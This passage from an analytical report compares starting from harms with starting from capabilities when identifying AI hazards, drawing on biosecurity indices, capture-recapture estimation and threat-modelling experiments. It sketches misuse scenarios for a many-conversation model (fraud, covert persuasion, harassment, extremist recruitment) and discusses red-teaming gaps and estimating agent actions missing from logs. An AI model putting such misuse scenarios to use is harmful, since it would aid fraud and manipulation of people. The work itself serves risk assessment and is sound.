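The ability to keep up 40,000 close conversations at once is unusual because of the number. If one person can manage 20, the same work would take 2,000 people, all of whom would need training, pay and some reason to keep quiet about any wrongdoing. The analyst can then ask, more concretely, who would want 2,000 attentive, tireless people to talk to strangers, and for what purpose.

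A model that can sustain many long conversations at once would be of obvious use to fraudsters, since schemes such as pig butchering depend on patiently winning trust. A government or political group could use it for covert persuasion, with the model posing as thousands of ordinary citizens who befriend people and gradually win them over to a view. People who wanted to intimidate journalists or former partners could direct the conversations at far fewer targets, so that each received messages from hundreds of apparently different people.

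Extremist recruiters face a different problem because very few people are receptive to them. If one person in 10,000 would respond, a recruiter who can talk to 20 people will probably find nobody, while one who can talk to 40,000 will find four on average. Four recruits would be far too few for a political campaign, but they could be enough for a terrorist attack. An analyst who considered only the model's average persuasiveness would miss this danger.

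All four of these harms involve someone who intends to mislead or hurt people. But the company that made the model might also use it to run a companionship service whose users know they are talking to an AI. Some users come to rely on a companion that is always available and never needs anything in return, and they lose touch with other people or become distressed when the service changes. Nobody has to break the rules for this to happen. The model is working as designed, and the users may be very satisfied with it.

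| Candidate harm | Who uses the capability | People affected | Access the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Criminal groups | People with savings | Ways to contact strangers; a way to receive money |
| Covert political persuasion | Governments or political groups | Voters | Many accounts that look human |
| Harassment | Hostile individuals or groups | A few chosen targets | Many accounts; the targets' contact details |
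| Extremist recruitment | Extremist organisations | A receptive few among many | Ways to contact strangers; private channels |
| Emotional dependence | A legitimate company and its users | The users themselves | A chat service that remembers its users |

The last column shows why affordances belong in the analysis. If the developer stopped the model from contacting strangers and running social media accounts, the first four harms would become much harder to carry out. Emotional dependence would be unaffected, because the users who become dependent start the conversations themselves. Limiting the model's memory would do more to reduce dependence, but would also make the model worse for many harmless purposes, such as tutoring.

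Suppose an analyst begins with fraud instead. They find that winning trust is a bottleneck and arrive at the same capability. They test whether the model can win people's trust and persuade them to make a payment, and they recommend warnings about suspicious transfers and checks for fake identities. These steps are sensible, but they give the analyst no reason to ask what else the capability could do, such as create emotional dependence. An AI companion that never asks for money would pass the payment test, and honest labelling as an AI would satisfy the identity check.

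They could have found dependence by starting from a broader list of outcomes that included harm to mental health. Not every capability-first analyst would find it either. Someone who asked only how criminals could misuse the model would stop after the first four harms. Someone who closely followed Shevlane and colleagues might stop there too, because they focus on extreme harms from misuse or misalignment and set aside risks that depend especially heavily on wider social forces. It is more useful to ask what anyone could do with the capability, including people who use it as intended.

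Each candidate needs some scrutiny before it gets a full threat model. Harassment on this scale may badly harm a few people without being catastrophic, so a developer might pass it to the team that handles ordinary abuse. Covert persuasion could have much larger effects, though these may be hard to measure. OpenAI, which uses five criteria to decide what to track, handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework.

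A threat model for emotional dependence would be unusual in having no attacker. The cause would be a popular companion service with a business reason to keep people talking. Users might move from casual to daily use, then confide in the companion instead of in friends, and end up isolated or distressed. The most vulnerable might be those who were already lonely. As a baseline, the analyst could use earlier chatbots or whatever these people would otherwise have done with their time.

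Such a threat model also suggests a different test, because an hour-long laboratory exercise couldn't show whether someone becomes dependent over six months. Song and colleagues note that field tests can assess how an AI system affects its users' mental health, and that developers could run them like clinical drug trials, starting with small controlled groups and gradually expanding. These tests would take longer than an automated benchmark, but the harm also takes time to develop.

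### Ranking capabilities in biology

People who study biological threats have worked forward from capabilities for some time. The US Department of Defense asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to assess the security implications of synthetic biology, the use of engineering methods to modify or create organisms. The resulting report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), ranked twelve capabilities by how much concern they deserved.

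The committee considered four factors: how usable the technology was, how well it would work as a weapon, what resources and skills its users would need, and how far others could prevent or reduce the damage. These correspond quite closely to the steps an AI analyst follows, except that the committee considered safeguards from the start. It first assessed each capability qualitatively on its own, then compared it with the others.

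The committee put three capabilities in the highest of five tiers, two in the second, four in the third, two in the fourth and one in the lowest. Re-creating known dangerous viruses went in the highest tier, partly because the technology was readily available. Creating entirely new pathogens went in the fourth, because designing them was still very difficult. A ranking by worst possible outcome alone might have reversed the two. The committee put harming a population by spreading a genetic change through human reproduction in the lowest tier, because the attacker would have to wait generations.

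The committee called its ranking a snapshot. For the capabilities it considered constrained, it identified the main barriers and the scientific developments that could lower them, so that officials would know what to monitor. It also warned that lists of known dangerous organisms would not be enough to manage the risks of synthetic biology. Such lists help control access to existing microbes, but someone who can modify organisms is not limited to those on the list.

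RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took a similar approach to AI tools for biology. They defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and experiment automation, and then searched for examples. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the researchers found 1,131 tools and selected 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment. They scored each on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores.

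RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", which indicates high concern, and another 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Zakaria notes that more than 60% of the Red tools were open source. A developer can't recall an open tool once people have downloaded it.

The index is useful for deciding where to look first, but a "Red" rating doesn't mean that an attack is likely, and it doesn't identify an attacker or a plan. As Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, outsiders also have difficulty checking the ratings because the index doesn't disclose which tools were finalists, though publishing a list of the most worrying tools would be an obvious security risk. The ratings also date quickly, since most of the finalists had appeared in the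 18 months before the research. RAND is now developing a continuously updated version that will search for new tools and flag some for expert review.

To estimate the risk from a worrying capability, researchers need to add probabilities and consequences. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, starts with thresholds of AI capability and uses a six-parameter model to estimate how reaching them might affect society. The model covers the number of people with the resources and intent to attack, their chances of technical and operational success, the likelihood of an epidemic, and the number of deaths. Because bioterrorism is rare, GovAI combines case studies with comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews.

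Dividing the risk in this way can change how important a capability looks. If expected harm is the product of the stages, a model that doubles the number of capable attackers and triples their chance of technical success increases it sixfold. A model with a higher capability score that improves only one stage, by 50%, increases expected harm by just 50%. An analyst couldn't tell from the capability scores alone which model was more dangerous.

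### New dangers and false alarms

Working forward is attractive mainly because it lets people notice a danger before anyone has named the harm. An organisation that regularly searches for new biological tools can find one whose misuse nobody has yet described. The analyst still needs to recognise that a capability is dangerous.

Working forward from a capability produces many false alarms. Suppose an analyst derives 200 candidate harms, of which ten are serious. A quick screening keeps 90% of the serious ones and, by mistake, 10% of the others. That leaves nine serious harms and 19 others, so about two-thirds of the threat models the analyst then builds will be for harms that aren't serious. A stricter screening would reduce the wasted work but would probably also discard more of the serious harms.

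It can take years to learn whether listing a capability as dangerous was a false alarm or an early warning. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues included help with biological weapons on their list of dangerous capabilities. RAND later published the final results of a study that found the language models available when it was run did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argues that newer models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models, but anyone who had removed the capability from the list after the first would have had to put it back after the second.

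Capability-first analysis also depends heavily on what people choose to measure. Most tests are short because short tests are cheap to run and easy to score. Testing whether a model can maintain a friendship with each of 40,000 people for months would be expensive and hard to score. Developers who list only the abilities they have benchmarks for may miss this one, however thoroughly they test the others.

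Someone who doesn't know the field can learn little from even a good measurement. A software engineer can see that a model writes convincing messages, but it takes someone familiar with fraud to know that many scams are limited by the difficulty of winning trust, and someone who understands loneliness to see why an agreeable companion could be a problem. The National Academies' committee valued its framework partly because it gave biologists a place in the assessment alongside experts in intelligence and public health. Brent and McKelvey want the tests themselves to draw on this kind of knowledge. They recommend benchmarks based on the tasks that someone developing a biological weapon would have to complete, so the people measuring the capability must already understand how the harm would happen.

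## Why each direction leaves gaps

A simple model illustrates which harms each approach misses. Suppose that every harm *h* requires a set of capabilities, R(*h*), and that a developer has written a list of harms and measured some of its AI model's capabilities. Threat-model-first search misses *h* if it isn't on the list, and capability-first search misses *h* if the developer hasn't measured every capability in R(*h*).

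This is only an illustration, and it is optimistic. It assumes that a developer who lists a harm works out correctly how it could happen, and that a developer who has measured all the necessary capabilities realises what they could do together.

### Four harms

Suppose the developer has measured capabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, but not *d* or *e*.

| Harm | Capabilities it needs | On the list? | All measured? | Which approach finds it |
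|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b*, *c* | Yes | Yes | Both |
| 2 | *a*, *c* | No | Yes | Capability-first only |
| 3 | *b*, *d* | Yes | No | Threat-model-first only |
| 4 | *a*, *e* | No | No | Neither |

Suppose a developer has measured how well its model converses and remembers, but lists only crimes as threats. For that developer, emotional dependence on an AI companion would resemble harm 2. If a developer lists fraud but has never tested whether its models can move money, fraud that relies on automated laundering would resemble harm 3.

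Working back from harm 3 also gives the developer a reason to measure *d*. After that, capability-first search can find unlisted harms that need *d* together with *a*, *b* or *c*. Neither search finds harm 4, because neither leads to *e*.

Wisakanto and colleagues classify AI risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether assessors understand them. Harm 2 roughly fits their category of "unknown knowns", risks that people implicitly understand but haven't noticed. They suggest monitoring deployed systems and critically reviewing assumptions for these risks. Harm 4 is an "unknown unknown", for which they suggest exploring how a system could fail, repeating the assessment, and allowing an ample margin in the estimated risk.

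Harms rarely have one fixed set of requirements. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the severity of a threat depends on autonomy, access to outside systems and the strength of safeguards as well as capability, and that the important factors differ between pathways. For example, people can do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy. R(*h*) should therefore include affordances. A harm that can happen in three ways also needs three versions of R(*h*), and the developer might overlook any of them.

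Developers may also underestimate a capability they have measured. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step.

### Too many combinations to check

In the model, capability-first search finds harm 2 as soon as the developer has measured *a* and *c*. In practice, someone also has to think of combining *a* and *c*. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, so analysts can't just consider them one at a time.

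A model with 20 capabilities has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs of capabilities and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 possible triples. The hazard also depends on who uses the capabilities and against what. With five types of actor and ten types of target, the triples alone produce 1,140 × 5 × 10 = 57,000 cases. At 15 minutes per case, one analyst would need about seven years of full-time work. A 21st capability would form a new triple with each of the 190 existing pairs, adding 9,500 cases.

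Engineers had this problem long before AI developers did. Vesely and colleagues consider it "simply impossible" to identify every hazard of a complex system, alone and in combination, so time, money and staff determine how far an inductive search can go. One of them had worked as a draftsman on plans for minesweepers, where separate groups drew the hull, the wiring and the plumbing. When someone tried to combine the drawings for one compartment, they found that a drain from the toilet on the deck above would stop the door from opening properly. Each group could have checked its own drawings carefully and still missed this.

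Most of the 57,000 cases would be harmless or absurd, but it is hard to know which ones analysts can skip. If they study only triples that contain a worrying pair, they could miss threats like the attack plan in Wisakanto and colleagues' example, which works only with all three of its ingredients. Keeping any combination that might plausibly contribute to a serious harm is more sensible, but it works only for harms analysts can already imagine, which is also the main weakness of a threat list.

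Developers can also search without a checklist through open-ended red-teaming, in which people try to misuse a system or make it fail and can follow up anything unexpected. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming language models, warns that these testers tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, particularly when incentives reward finding harms that are easy to identify. They may produce many versions of the same few attacks and leave other areas untested. Bengio and colleagues add that the risks a red team covers depend on who is in it, what instructions they have and which tools the model can use, and caution that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low.

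### Paths nobody described

Threat-model-first search reduces the number of combinations by considering only those that could lead to a listed harm, so it does not cover unlisted harms. NASA cautions that a fault tree is "not a model of all possible system failures". It includes only the causes of one chosen failure, and only those that the analyst considers realistic.

A judgement about which attacks are realistic can go out of date when models improve. Suppose a developer lists attacks on company networks as a harm, and its analysts describe a path that begins with a software flaw. They test each new model's ability to find such flaws. A later model can also hold a convincing phone conversation in an employee's voice, and an attacker uses it to persuade the help desk to reset a password. The developer listed the right harm, but its tests miss this attack because it doesn't require a software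 flaw. To find this path in advance, someone would have had to notice the voice capability and ask what it made possible.

The paths nobody described become relatively more important as a developer deals with the others. Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with an analyst who considers events with a probability of about 10⁻³ and ignores those with a probability of about 10⁻⁴. Engineers add a backup, so the system fails only if two independent events both happen, and the calculated probability of failure drops to 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The ignored events still have a probability of about 10⁻⁴, so the system is about 100 times more likely to fail than the analyst believes. Similarly, an AI developer with excellent safeguards against every listed path could greatly overestimate how safe its model is.

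Analysts can extend their lists with taxonomies and records of past incidents. Ziosi and colleagues note that taxonomies may give a misleading sense of completeness. Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted public attention over the most likely or severe ones.

Red-teaming could also reveal risks missing from a developer's list, if the developer uses the results to look for them. Stelling and colleagues gave the chipmaker NVIDIA 10% for how its safety framework incorporates red-teaming findings, because the process picks up only risks the company has already specified. They recommend open-ended red-teaming, followed by new risk modelling whenever testers discover an unexpected risk or path to harm.

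### Estimating how many hazards remain

Taylor argues in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have yet to investigate. Software engineers have a method for estimating how many defects their inspectors have missed, which is a more modest task.

The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from biology. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, in Denmark, and Lincoln independently developed it for waterfowl in 1930. A biologist catches, marks and releases some animals, then catches a second sample. If half of the second sample is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

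Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace the use of capture-recapture in software to 1972, when Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and counting how many testers found. Critics objected that planted defects were much easier to find than natural ones. In 1973, Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester, so that any defect found by both testers counted as recaptured. According to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, the method was introduced in 1992 to software inspections, in which people read documents or code looking for defects.

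The same arithmetic can be applied to hazards. Suppose team A lists 20 hazards, team B lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's hazards. If it was equally good at finding the hazards team A missed, its 15 hazards are half of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 hazards, so they have probably missed about five.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the formula from a table like this one:

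| | Team B found | Team B missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A found** | 10 | 10 |
| **Team A missed** | 5 | unknown |

If the searches are independent, team B's ratio of found to missed hazards should be the same in both rows. It is 10 to 10 in the top row, so the unknown number must be 5. El-Emam and Laitenberger favour Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples and gives (21 × 16) / 11 − 1 ≈ 29.5 here. It also gives an answer when the lists have no hazards in common, whereas the original formula would divide by zero.

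Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried the method on real hazard lists. Two contractors competing for a UK Ministry of Defence contract had separately analysed the safety of equipment for a land vehicle. Halfway through the assessment, they had listed 45 and 33 hazards for the basic system, with 22 in common, which made 56 known hazards out of an estimated 67.5. One contractor had missed excessive vibration, and the other had missed inadequate ventilation. By the end, their lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, which made 46 known hazards out of an estimated 46.9.

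The second estimate was that less than one hazard remained to be found, but the estimated total had also fallen by almost a third. The contractors may have merged or dropped entries as their work matured, and a different auditor compared the lists the second time. Matching hazards takes judgement. For example, one contractor listed "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. If the first auditor had found 27 matches instead of 22, the estimated number of missing hazards would have been 4 instead of 11.5.

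### When both teams miss the same things

The formula assumes that the teams search independently, but teams studying AI hazards may well read the same papers, incident reports and safety frameworks. Suppose the two invented teams still list 20 and 15 hazards, but their shared reading raises the overlap from 10 to 14. The estimated total is now 20 × 15 / 14 ≈ 21.4, and the teams know of 21. They have found four fewer hazards than before, but by this estimate almost none remain to be found.

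Two lists can overlap too much even if the teams have no sources in common, because some hazards are easier to find than others. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections of documents with 30 defects. In one version, 10 defects were easy to find and 20 were hard. Each of the two inspectors had a 72% chance of finding each easy defect and an 8% chance of finding each hard one, so together they found about 12 on average. Over 1,000 simulations, the original formula's median estimate was about 13 defects, which was 57% too low. A typical pair would have thought they had missed one defect when they had missed about 18. When all 30 defects were easy, the median error was only about 3%.

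Real inspections have produced similar errors. Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who had inspected documents with a known number of defects. The estimates were generally too low, and none of the versions tested was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. The version Briand and colleagues recommend, which allows for some defects to be harder to find than others, was typically 27% too low with three inspectors.

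Adding lists helps much less if they tend to have the same gaps. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. The test system had two kinds of activity log, which outages interrupted at the same time, and a separate record of the state the agents left their environment in. With all three sources, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs, out of 300 planned. With only the two activity logs, it did so in 10. Two threat lists based on the same literature are like the two activity logs. A list from fraud investigators who work from their own cases might be more like the separate record.

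A bad estimate can also look as precise as a good one. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the environment's final state. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, although the intervals were barely wider.

Specialisation causes the opposite error. Briand and colleagues note that inspectors who look for different types of defect will find fewer defects in common, which makes the estimated total too high. This could easily happen with one threat-model-first team and one capability-first team. In an extreme case, there might be 40 hazards, with each team able to find only a separate 20. If the teams found 18 and 16 hazards, with none in common, Chapman's formula would give a total of (19 × 17) / 1 − 1 = 322. A developer could have both teams use both approaches, but the teams would then be more likely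 to miss the same hazards.

The four-harm example shows a more basic problem with capture-recapture. Threat-model-first search finds harms 1 and 3, and capability-first search finds harms 1 and 2, so the estimated total is 2 × 2 / 1 = 4, which is correct. If there were ten more harms like harm 4, which neither search finds, the estimate would still be 4, although there would be 14 harms. Capture-recapture can estimate how many hazards the teams could have found but happened to miss, but not how many neither team had any chance of finding.

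The method can still help a developer decide whether to keep looking. El-Emam and Laitenberger found that Chapman's version led to better decisions about repeating an inspection than the usual practice of never repeating one. Unless the teams have specialised, a high estimate of missing hazards is a good reason to continue. A low estimate is a much weaker reason to stop, since both teams may have found only the hazards that are easy to find.

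Any estimate will also go out of date quickly. The formula assumes a fixed number of hazards, which is reasonable for a document that nobody changes during an inspection. But people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect this to keep creating new pathways to harm. In the earlier count, a 21st capability added 9,500 cases, and an estimate made before it appeared would not cover any hazards among them.

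## Experiments comparing hazard-finding methods

Security researchers have run experiments in which people search the same system for threats using different methods. Several of these methods are close to either the threat-model-first or the capability-first approach, though none matches either exactly.

### Attack trees and misuse cases

An attack tree is a fault tree with an attacker's goal at the top, such as stealing customers' card details, so building one closely resembles threat-model-first work. In misuse-case analysis, experts go through the functions a system offers its users and think of ways to abuse each one. This resembles capability-first work, but less closely, because designers chose and documented those functions, while a capability-first analyst also looks for abilities that nobody planned.

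Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in experiments with 63 students. According to *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015), the results suggested that attack trees help people find more threats, but Opdahl and Sindre didn't assess whether the threats were correct or relevant. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Kárpáti, Redda and colleagues, 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. The practitioners also tended to find more threats with attack trees, but they found more threats from the early stages of development with misuse cases. The starting point therefore seems to affect which threats people notice as well as how many.

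Scandariato and colleagues also describe two experiments, with 75 and 33 students, that compared misuse cases with related diagram techniques. Neither showed a significant difference in the number of threats the students found. All these techniques start from what a system or business process does, so perhaps the style of diagram matters less than the starting point.

### How much a checklist misses

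STRIDE, a method developed at Microsoft, starts from a system's parts. The analyst draws a diagram of the users, processes, data stores and data flows, then checks each against the relevant threats from a list of six types:

- spoofing (impersonating a user or program)
- tampering
- repudiation (denying having done something)
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege (gaining access that should be off limits)

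STRIDE is a hybrid of the two approaches. Going through a system's parts one by one resembles capability-first work, but STRIDE's six threat types amount to a short list of harms.

Scandariato and colleagues measured how well 57 master's students used STRIDE, but did not compare it with another method. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers. Their average *precision*, the share of reported threats that were correct, was 0.81, but their average *recall*, the share of existing threats that they found, was 0.36. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version with some security controls already in place, and their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31.

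The teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more correct threats, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Scandariato and colleagues saw no particular threat that teams kept missing, and suspected that the number of possibilities had overwhelmed the teams. A full analysis would have covered an average of 214 threats, although the diagrams averaged only 14 elements.

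These recall figures depend on the answer key. Two experts decided which threats in Microsoft's published catalogue applied to the system, and they accepted a student's threat only if it matched a catalogue entry. A student who named a realistic threat outside the catalogue would have lowered their team's precision. An experiment scored this way can't show whether a method helps people find unlisted hazards, and finding them is the main attraction of working forward from capabilities.

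The third-year teams' work also provides a little evidence about using two methods in turn. Before applying STRIDE, they wrote security requirements using a framework for protecting valuable assets from harm. All four teams assumed that users would log in securely, although their instructions explicitly asked them to address login security. After STRIDE, they added requirements for stronger passwords and time limits on sessions, and considered how customers could tell the real site from a scam. Some of the improvement may have come just from taking a second look.

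*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) tested whether analysts do better when they consider components in pairs. In the experiment, 110 master's students analysed the design of an Internet-of-Things system. One group considered each component alone, and the other considered pairs of interacting components. Tuma had expected performance to rise as analysts widened their view, but *Towards Efficiency and Quality Assurance in Threat Analysis of Software Systems* (Tuma, 2018) reports a recall of only about 0.5.

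Later papers give different accounts of what the comparison found. Tuma and other colleagues wrote in 2019 that it found no significant difference in precision, recall or productivity, whereas *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) describes a significant difference in recall. Neither account shows that considering pairs is better. The parallel with pairs of AI capabilities is also loose, because a system diagram shows which components interact, but no such diagram exists for a model's capabilities.

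### Starting from the most important assets

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment that most closely matches the two approaches. Two teams of automotive industry experts, seven people in all, analysed a system for updating a vehicle's software through a mobile app. Each team had three hours of training and up to six hours for the analysis.

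One team used ordinary STRIDE, which finds threats first and ranks them afterwards. The other used a "risk-first" version, and began by deciding which assets mattered most and what could go wrong with them, such as someone altering the vehicle's software. It then followed those assets through the system and considered only the threats that could affect them. The risk-first version resembles threat-model-first work, although both teams diagrammed the same system and used the same six threat types.

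| Threats reported | Risk-first team | Ordinary STRIDE team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, high priority | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct, medium priority | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct, low priority | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| **All correct** | **13** | **12** | **6** |
| Too vague to judge | 0 | 15 | |
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 | |

The two teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, six of them in common, for a total of 19. The risk-first team found eight high-priority threats, including all four that the other team found. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 26 correct threats (12 × 13 / 6), including those neither team found, but this may be too high because the teams were looking for different things.

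The risk-first team missed six threats that the STRIDE team found, two of medium priority and four of low priority. It had skipped three of them because its method allowed it to, and had judged the other three infeasible. Tuma accepts that the method isn't suitable for finding every threat.

A simple count of threats can mislead when some entries are vague. The STRIDE team reported 27 threats and the risk-first team 13, so by count alone the STRIDE team would look twice as productive. But 15 of its entries described neither a realistic attack nor a specific weakness. One was little more than "The phone can be hacked", whereas the risk-first team had worked out how an attacker could collect data from the app. If vague entries counted as errors, the STRIDE team's precision would fall from 100% to 44% (12/27). Opdahl and Sindre's result rests on counts that nobody checked for correctness, so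 it warrants some caution.

Only one team used each method, so the difference may have had more to do with the people than the methods. The risk-first team had an extra member, a trainee. The STRIDE team's domain expert arrived half an hour late on the last day, and the team finished about an hour early. Tuma and colleagues, some of whom had helped invent the risk-first method, chose the teams.

In a longer paper with the same main title, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues added a second automotive company, bringing the total to 15 practitioners. Those at the second company had little security experience and analysed a system for testing autonomous-driving components. Across both companies, the methods again produced about the same number of threats, and risk-first teams again found twice as many high-priority threats. Security expertise had only a small effect.

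This makes the result less likely to be due to who happened to be on each team, but the method's advantage comes partly from its design. Analysts who look only at the most important assets should find more high-priority threats, provided the serious threats involve those assets. Tuma and colleagues didn't investigate that assumption, though they saw nothing in either company to contradict it. For an AI developer, the equivalent assumption is that the worst harms are already on its list of outcomes.

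### Language models as analysts

Morozumi and Hayashi (2025), in *From Output to Process*, asked 23 language models to write risk scenarios for CrossConnect, an AI system built for a television broadcaster. CrossConnect paired up 28 people to exchange ideas and explained each match. Each model wrote 25 scenarios on three occasions, 1,725 in all. An expert counted a scenario as a "hit" if it matched an incident recorded during the real project. Hit rates ranged from 9.3% to 58.2%.

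Morozumi and Hayashi sorted the models by how they appeared to reason. Some first broke CrossConnect into its people, data flows and technologies, then considered what could go wrong with each. Others started from a fixed set of categories, such as fairness and privacy, and tried to fill each one. The rest started from abstract risks, such as "data leak" or "malware", and tried to fit them to the system. Averaging the published scores within each group gives a clear order:

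| Starting point | Models | Average hit rate | Range | Average share unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's parts | 5 | 47% | 33–58% | 5% |
| Fixed categories | 12 | 38% | 25–48% | 14% |
| Abstract risks | 6 | 22% | 9–31% | 30% |

Models that started from the system's parts gave the most specific scenarios. Two of these models identified a matching-algorithm bug that had occurred in practice. Models that started from categories tended to give correct but generic warnings, such as someone sending personal data without enough encryption. Those that started from abstract risks were often vague or misread the system. One warned that a data breach would make the data inaccessible, when the main danger was that outsiders would read it.

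The best group started from the system, as capability-first work does, and the other two started from types of harm. But a heading such as "privacy" is far from a threat model, and neither of the weaker groups worked back step by step from a particular harm. The result is therefore better evidence against stopping at a general category than against starting from a harm. The risk-first car team also started from what it wanted to protect, and its threats were the more specific ones.

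The evidence that the strategy caused the difference is weak too. Morozumi and Hayashi inferred each model's strategy rather than assigning it, using reasoning logs for eight models and the finished scenarios for the other 15. Specific scenarios counted as a sign of the first strategy, so the classification was partly circular, as they acknowledge. Among the eight models with logs, the strategies rank in the same order (48%, 37% and 31%), but only one model started from abstract risks, and all three that started from the system's parts were Google Gemini models, which may simply have been better at the task.

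A single expert scored every scenario and gave almost identical scores to a sample three months later, but could have been biased in the same way both times. For example, Morozumi and Hayashi praise a scenario about malware on the developer's home computer as specific to the system but treat one about the developer's home Wi-Fi as generic. The hit rate also doesn't measure what share of known incidents a model found, so a model could score well by describing the same few repeatedly. It would get no credit for a serious hazard that hadn't yet caused an incident.

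### How far the results apply to AI

All of these systems had a known design and purpose, so the students and engineers could draw the parts of a publishing system or a vehicle update and examine each one. A developer can also list a frontier model's tools and permissions, but has to discover many of its capabilities by testing. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse still immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on prompts, tools and other connected software. Capability-first search is therefore probably harder for AI than these experiments suggest.

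The threats were also mostly deliberate attacks on a system, so the experiments provide little evidence about harms with no attacker, such as emotional dependence on an AI companion. Many participants were students, so the low recall figures may underestimate how well professionals would do. But the attack-tree result also held for practitioners, and expertise had only a small effect at the two car companies, which is some reason not to dismiss the student results.

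The low recall is still a warning for AI developers, because the students missed most of the threats even though they had a detailed catalogue to consult and the publishing system was much simpler than a frontier model. The large differences between teams also suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on one team's list, whichever direction the team works in.

### A direct test on a frontier model

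None of these studies compares the two approaches on a frontier model. To do so, researchers would need to give every team the same model version, tools, permissions, time and testing budget. They would randomly assign teams to start from harms or from capabilities, and record the sessions to check that the teams followed their instructions.

The test would need many teams. If recall varied as much as it did among Scandariato and colleagues' ten teams, with a standard deviation of 0.25, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 at the usual 5% significance level would require about

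2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.15² ≈ 44 teams per direction.

An experiment with 88 teams of four would need 352 people. Researchers would need fewer if each team used both approaches, in random order and on two different models, because they could then compare each team's results from the two approaches. They could also run a much cheaper version with AI models as the analysts, randomly assigning the approach in the prompt. This would fix the main weakness in Morozumi and Hayashi's study, though the results might not hold for human teams.

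Teams shouldn't see one another's lists. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) follows a similar rule when an AI model generates test scenarios. The model doesn't see earlier scenarios, because examples tend to make it produce minor variations on them, and a separate review stage checks for variety. In the hazard experiment, at least two assessors would score each entry without knowing which direction produced it. They would rate severity separately and, like Tuma and colleagues, distinguish vague entries from incorrect ones.

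Creating the answer key would be the hardest part. Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on harms that can be directly linked to AI, and scoring teams against a list written in advance by experts would penalise original findings. Researchers could instead pool every team's entries and ask independent specialists to investigate each one, using the model itself where this was safe. They could also keep the lists sealed and compare them with incidents from the model's first year or two of use. Even this key would omit hazards that no team found and that had not yet caused an incident. To test whether teams can find something unexpected, researchers could secretly train an unusual but harmless ability into the model, although an artificial ability might be easier to find than a natural one.

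Developers can use both approaches, so the test should also measure what a second team adds. The two car teams found 13 and 12 correct threats separately and 19 combined, but two teams using the same approach might have done just as well. Researchers could compare pairs of teams using different approaches with pairs using the same one, giving each pair the same total hours. If the mixed pairs found more of the serious hazards, developers would have a reason to pay for both approaches instead of adding people to one.

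## Hazards found, missed and set aside since 2023

AI developers have published dated lists of hazards since 2023, so outsiders can now compare the lists with what happened. In each case, it matters whether the harm was on a list beforehand, whether anyone was measuring the capability behind it, and why any developer that wasn't tracking the harm had left it out.

A developer *misses* a hazard if nobody there has identified it, and *excludes* a hazard if it has identified it but decided not to track it. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because either way the hazard is absent from the safety framework. But a developer that misses hazards needs a better way of searching, while one that excludes the wrong hazards needs better criteria for deciding which to track.

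### What the criteria filter out

OpenAI and Meta have both published the criteria they use to decide what to track. A hazard has to meet all of them.

| Criterion | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal path to severe harm | There is a causal path to the outcome, with at least one scenario that testers can simulate |
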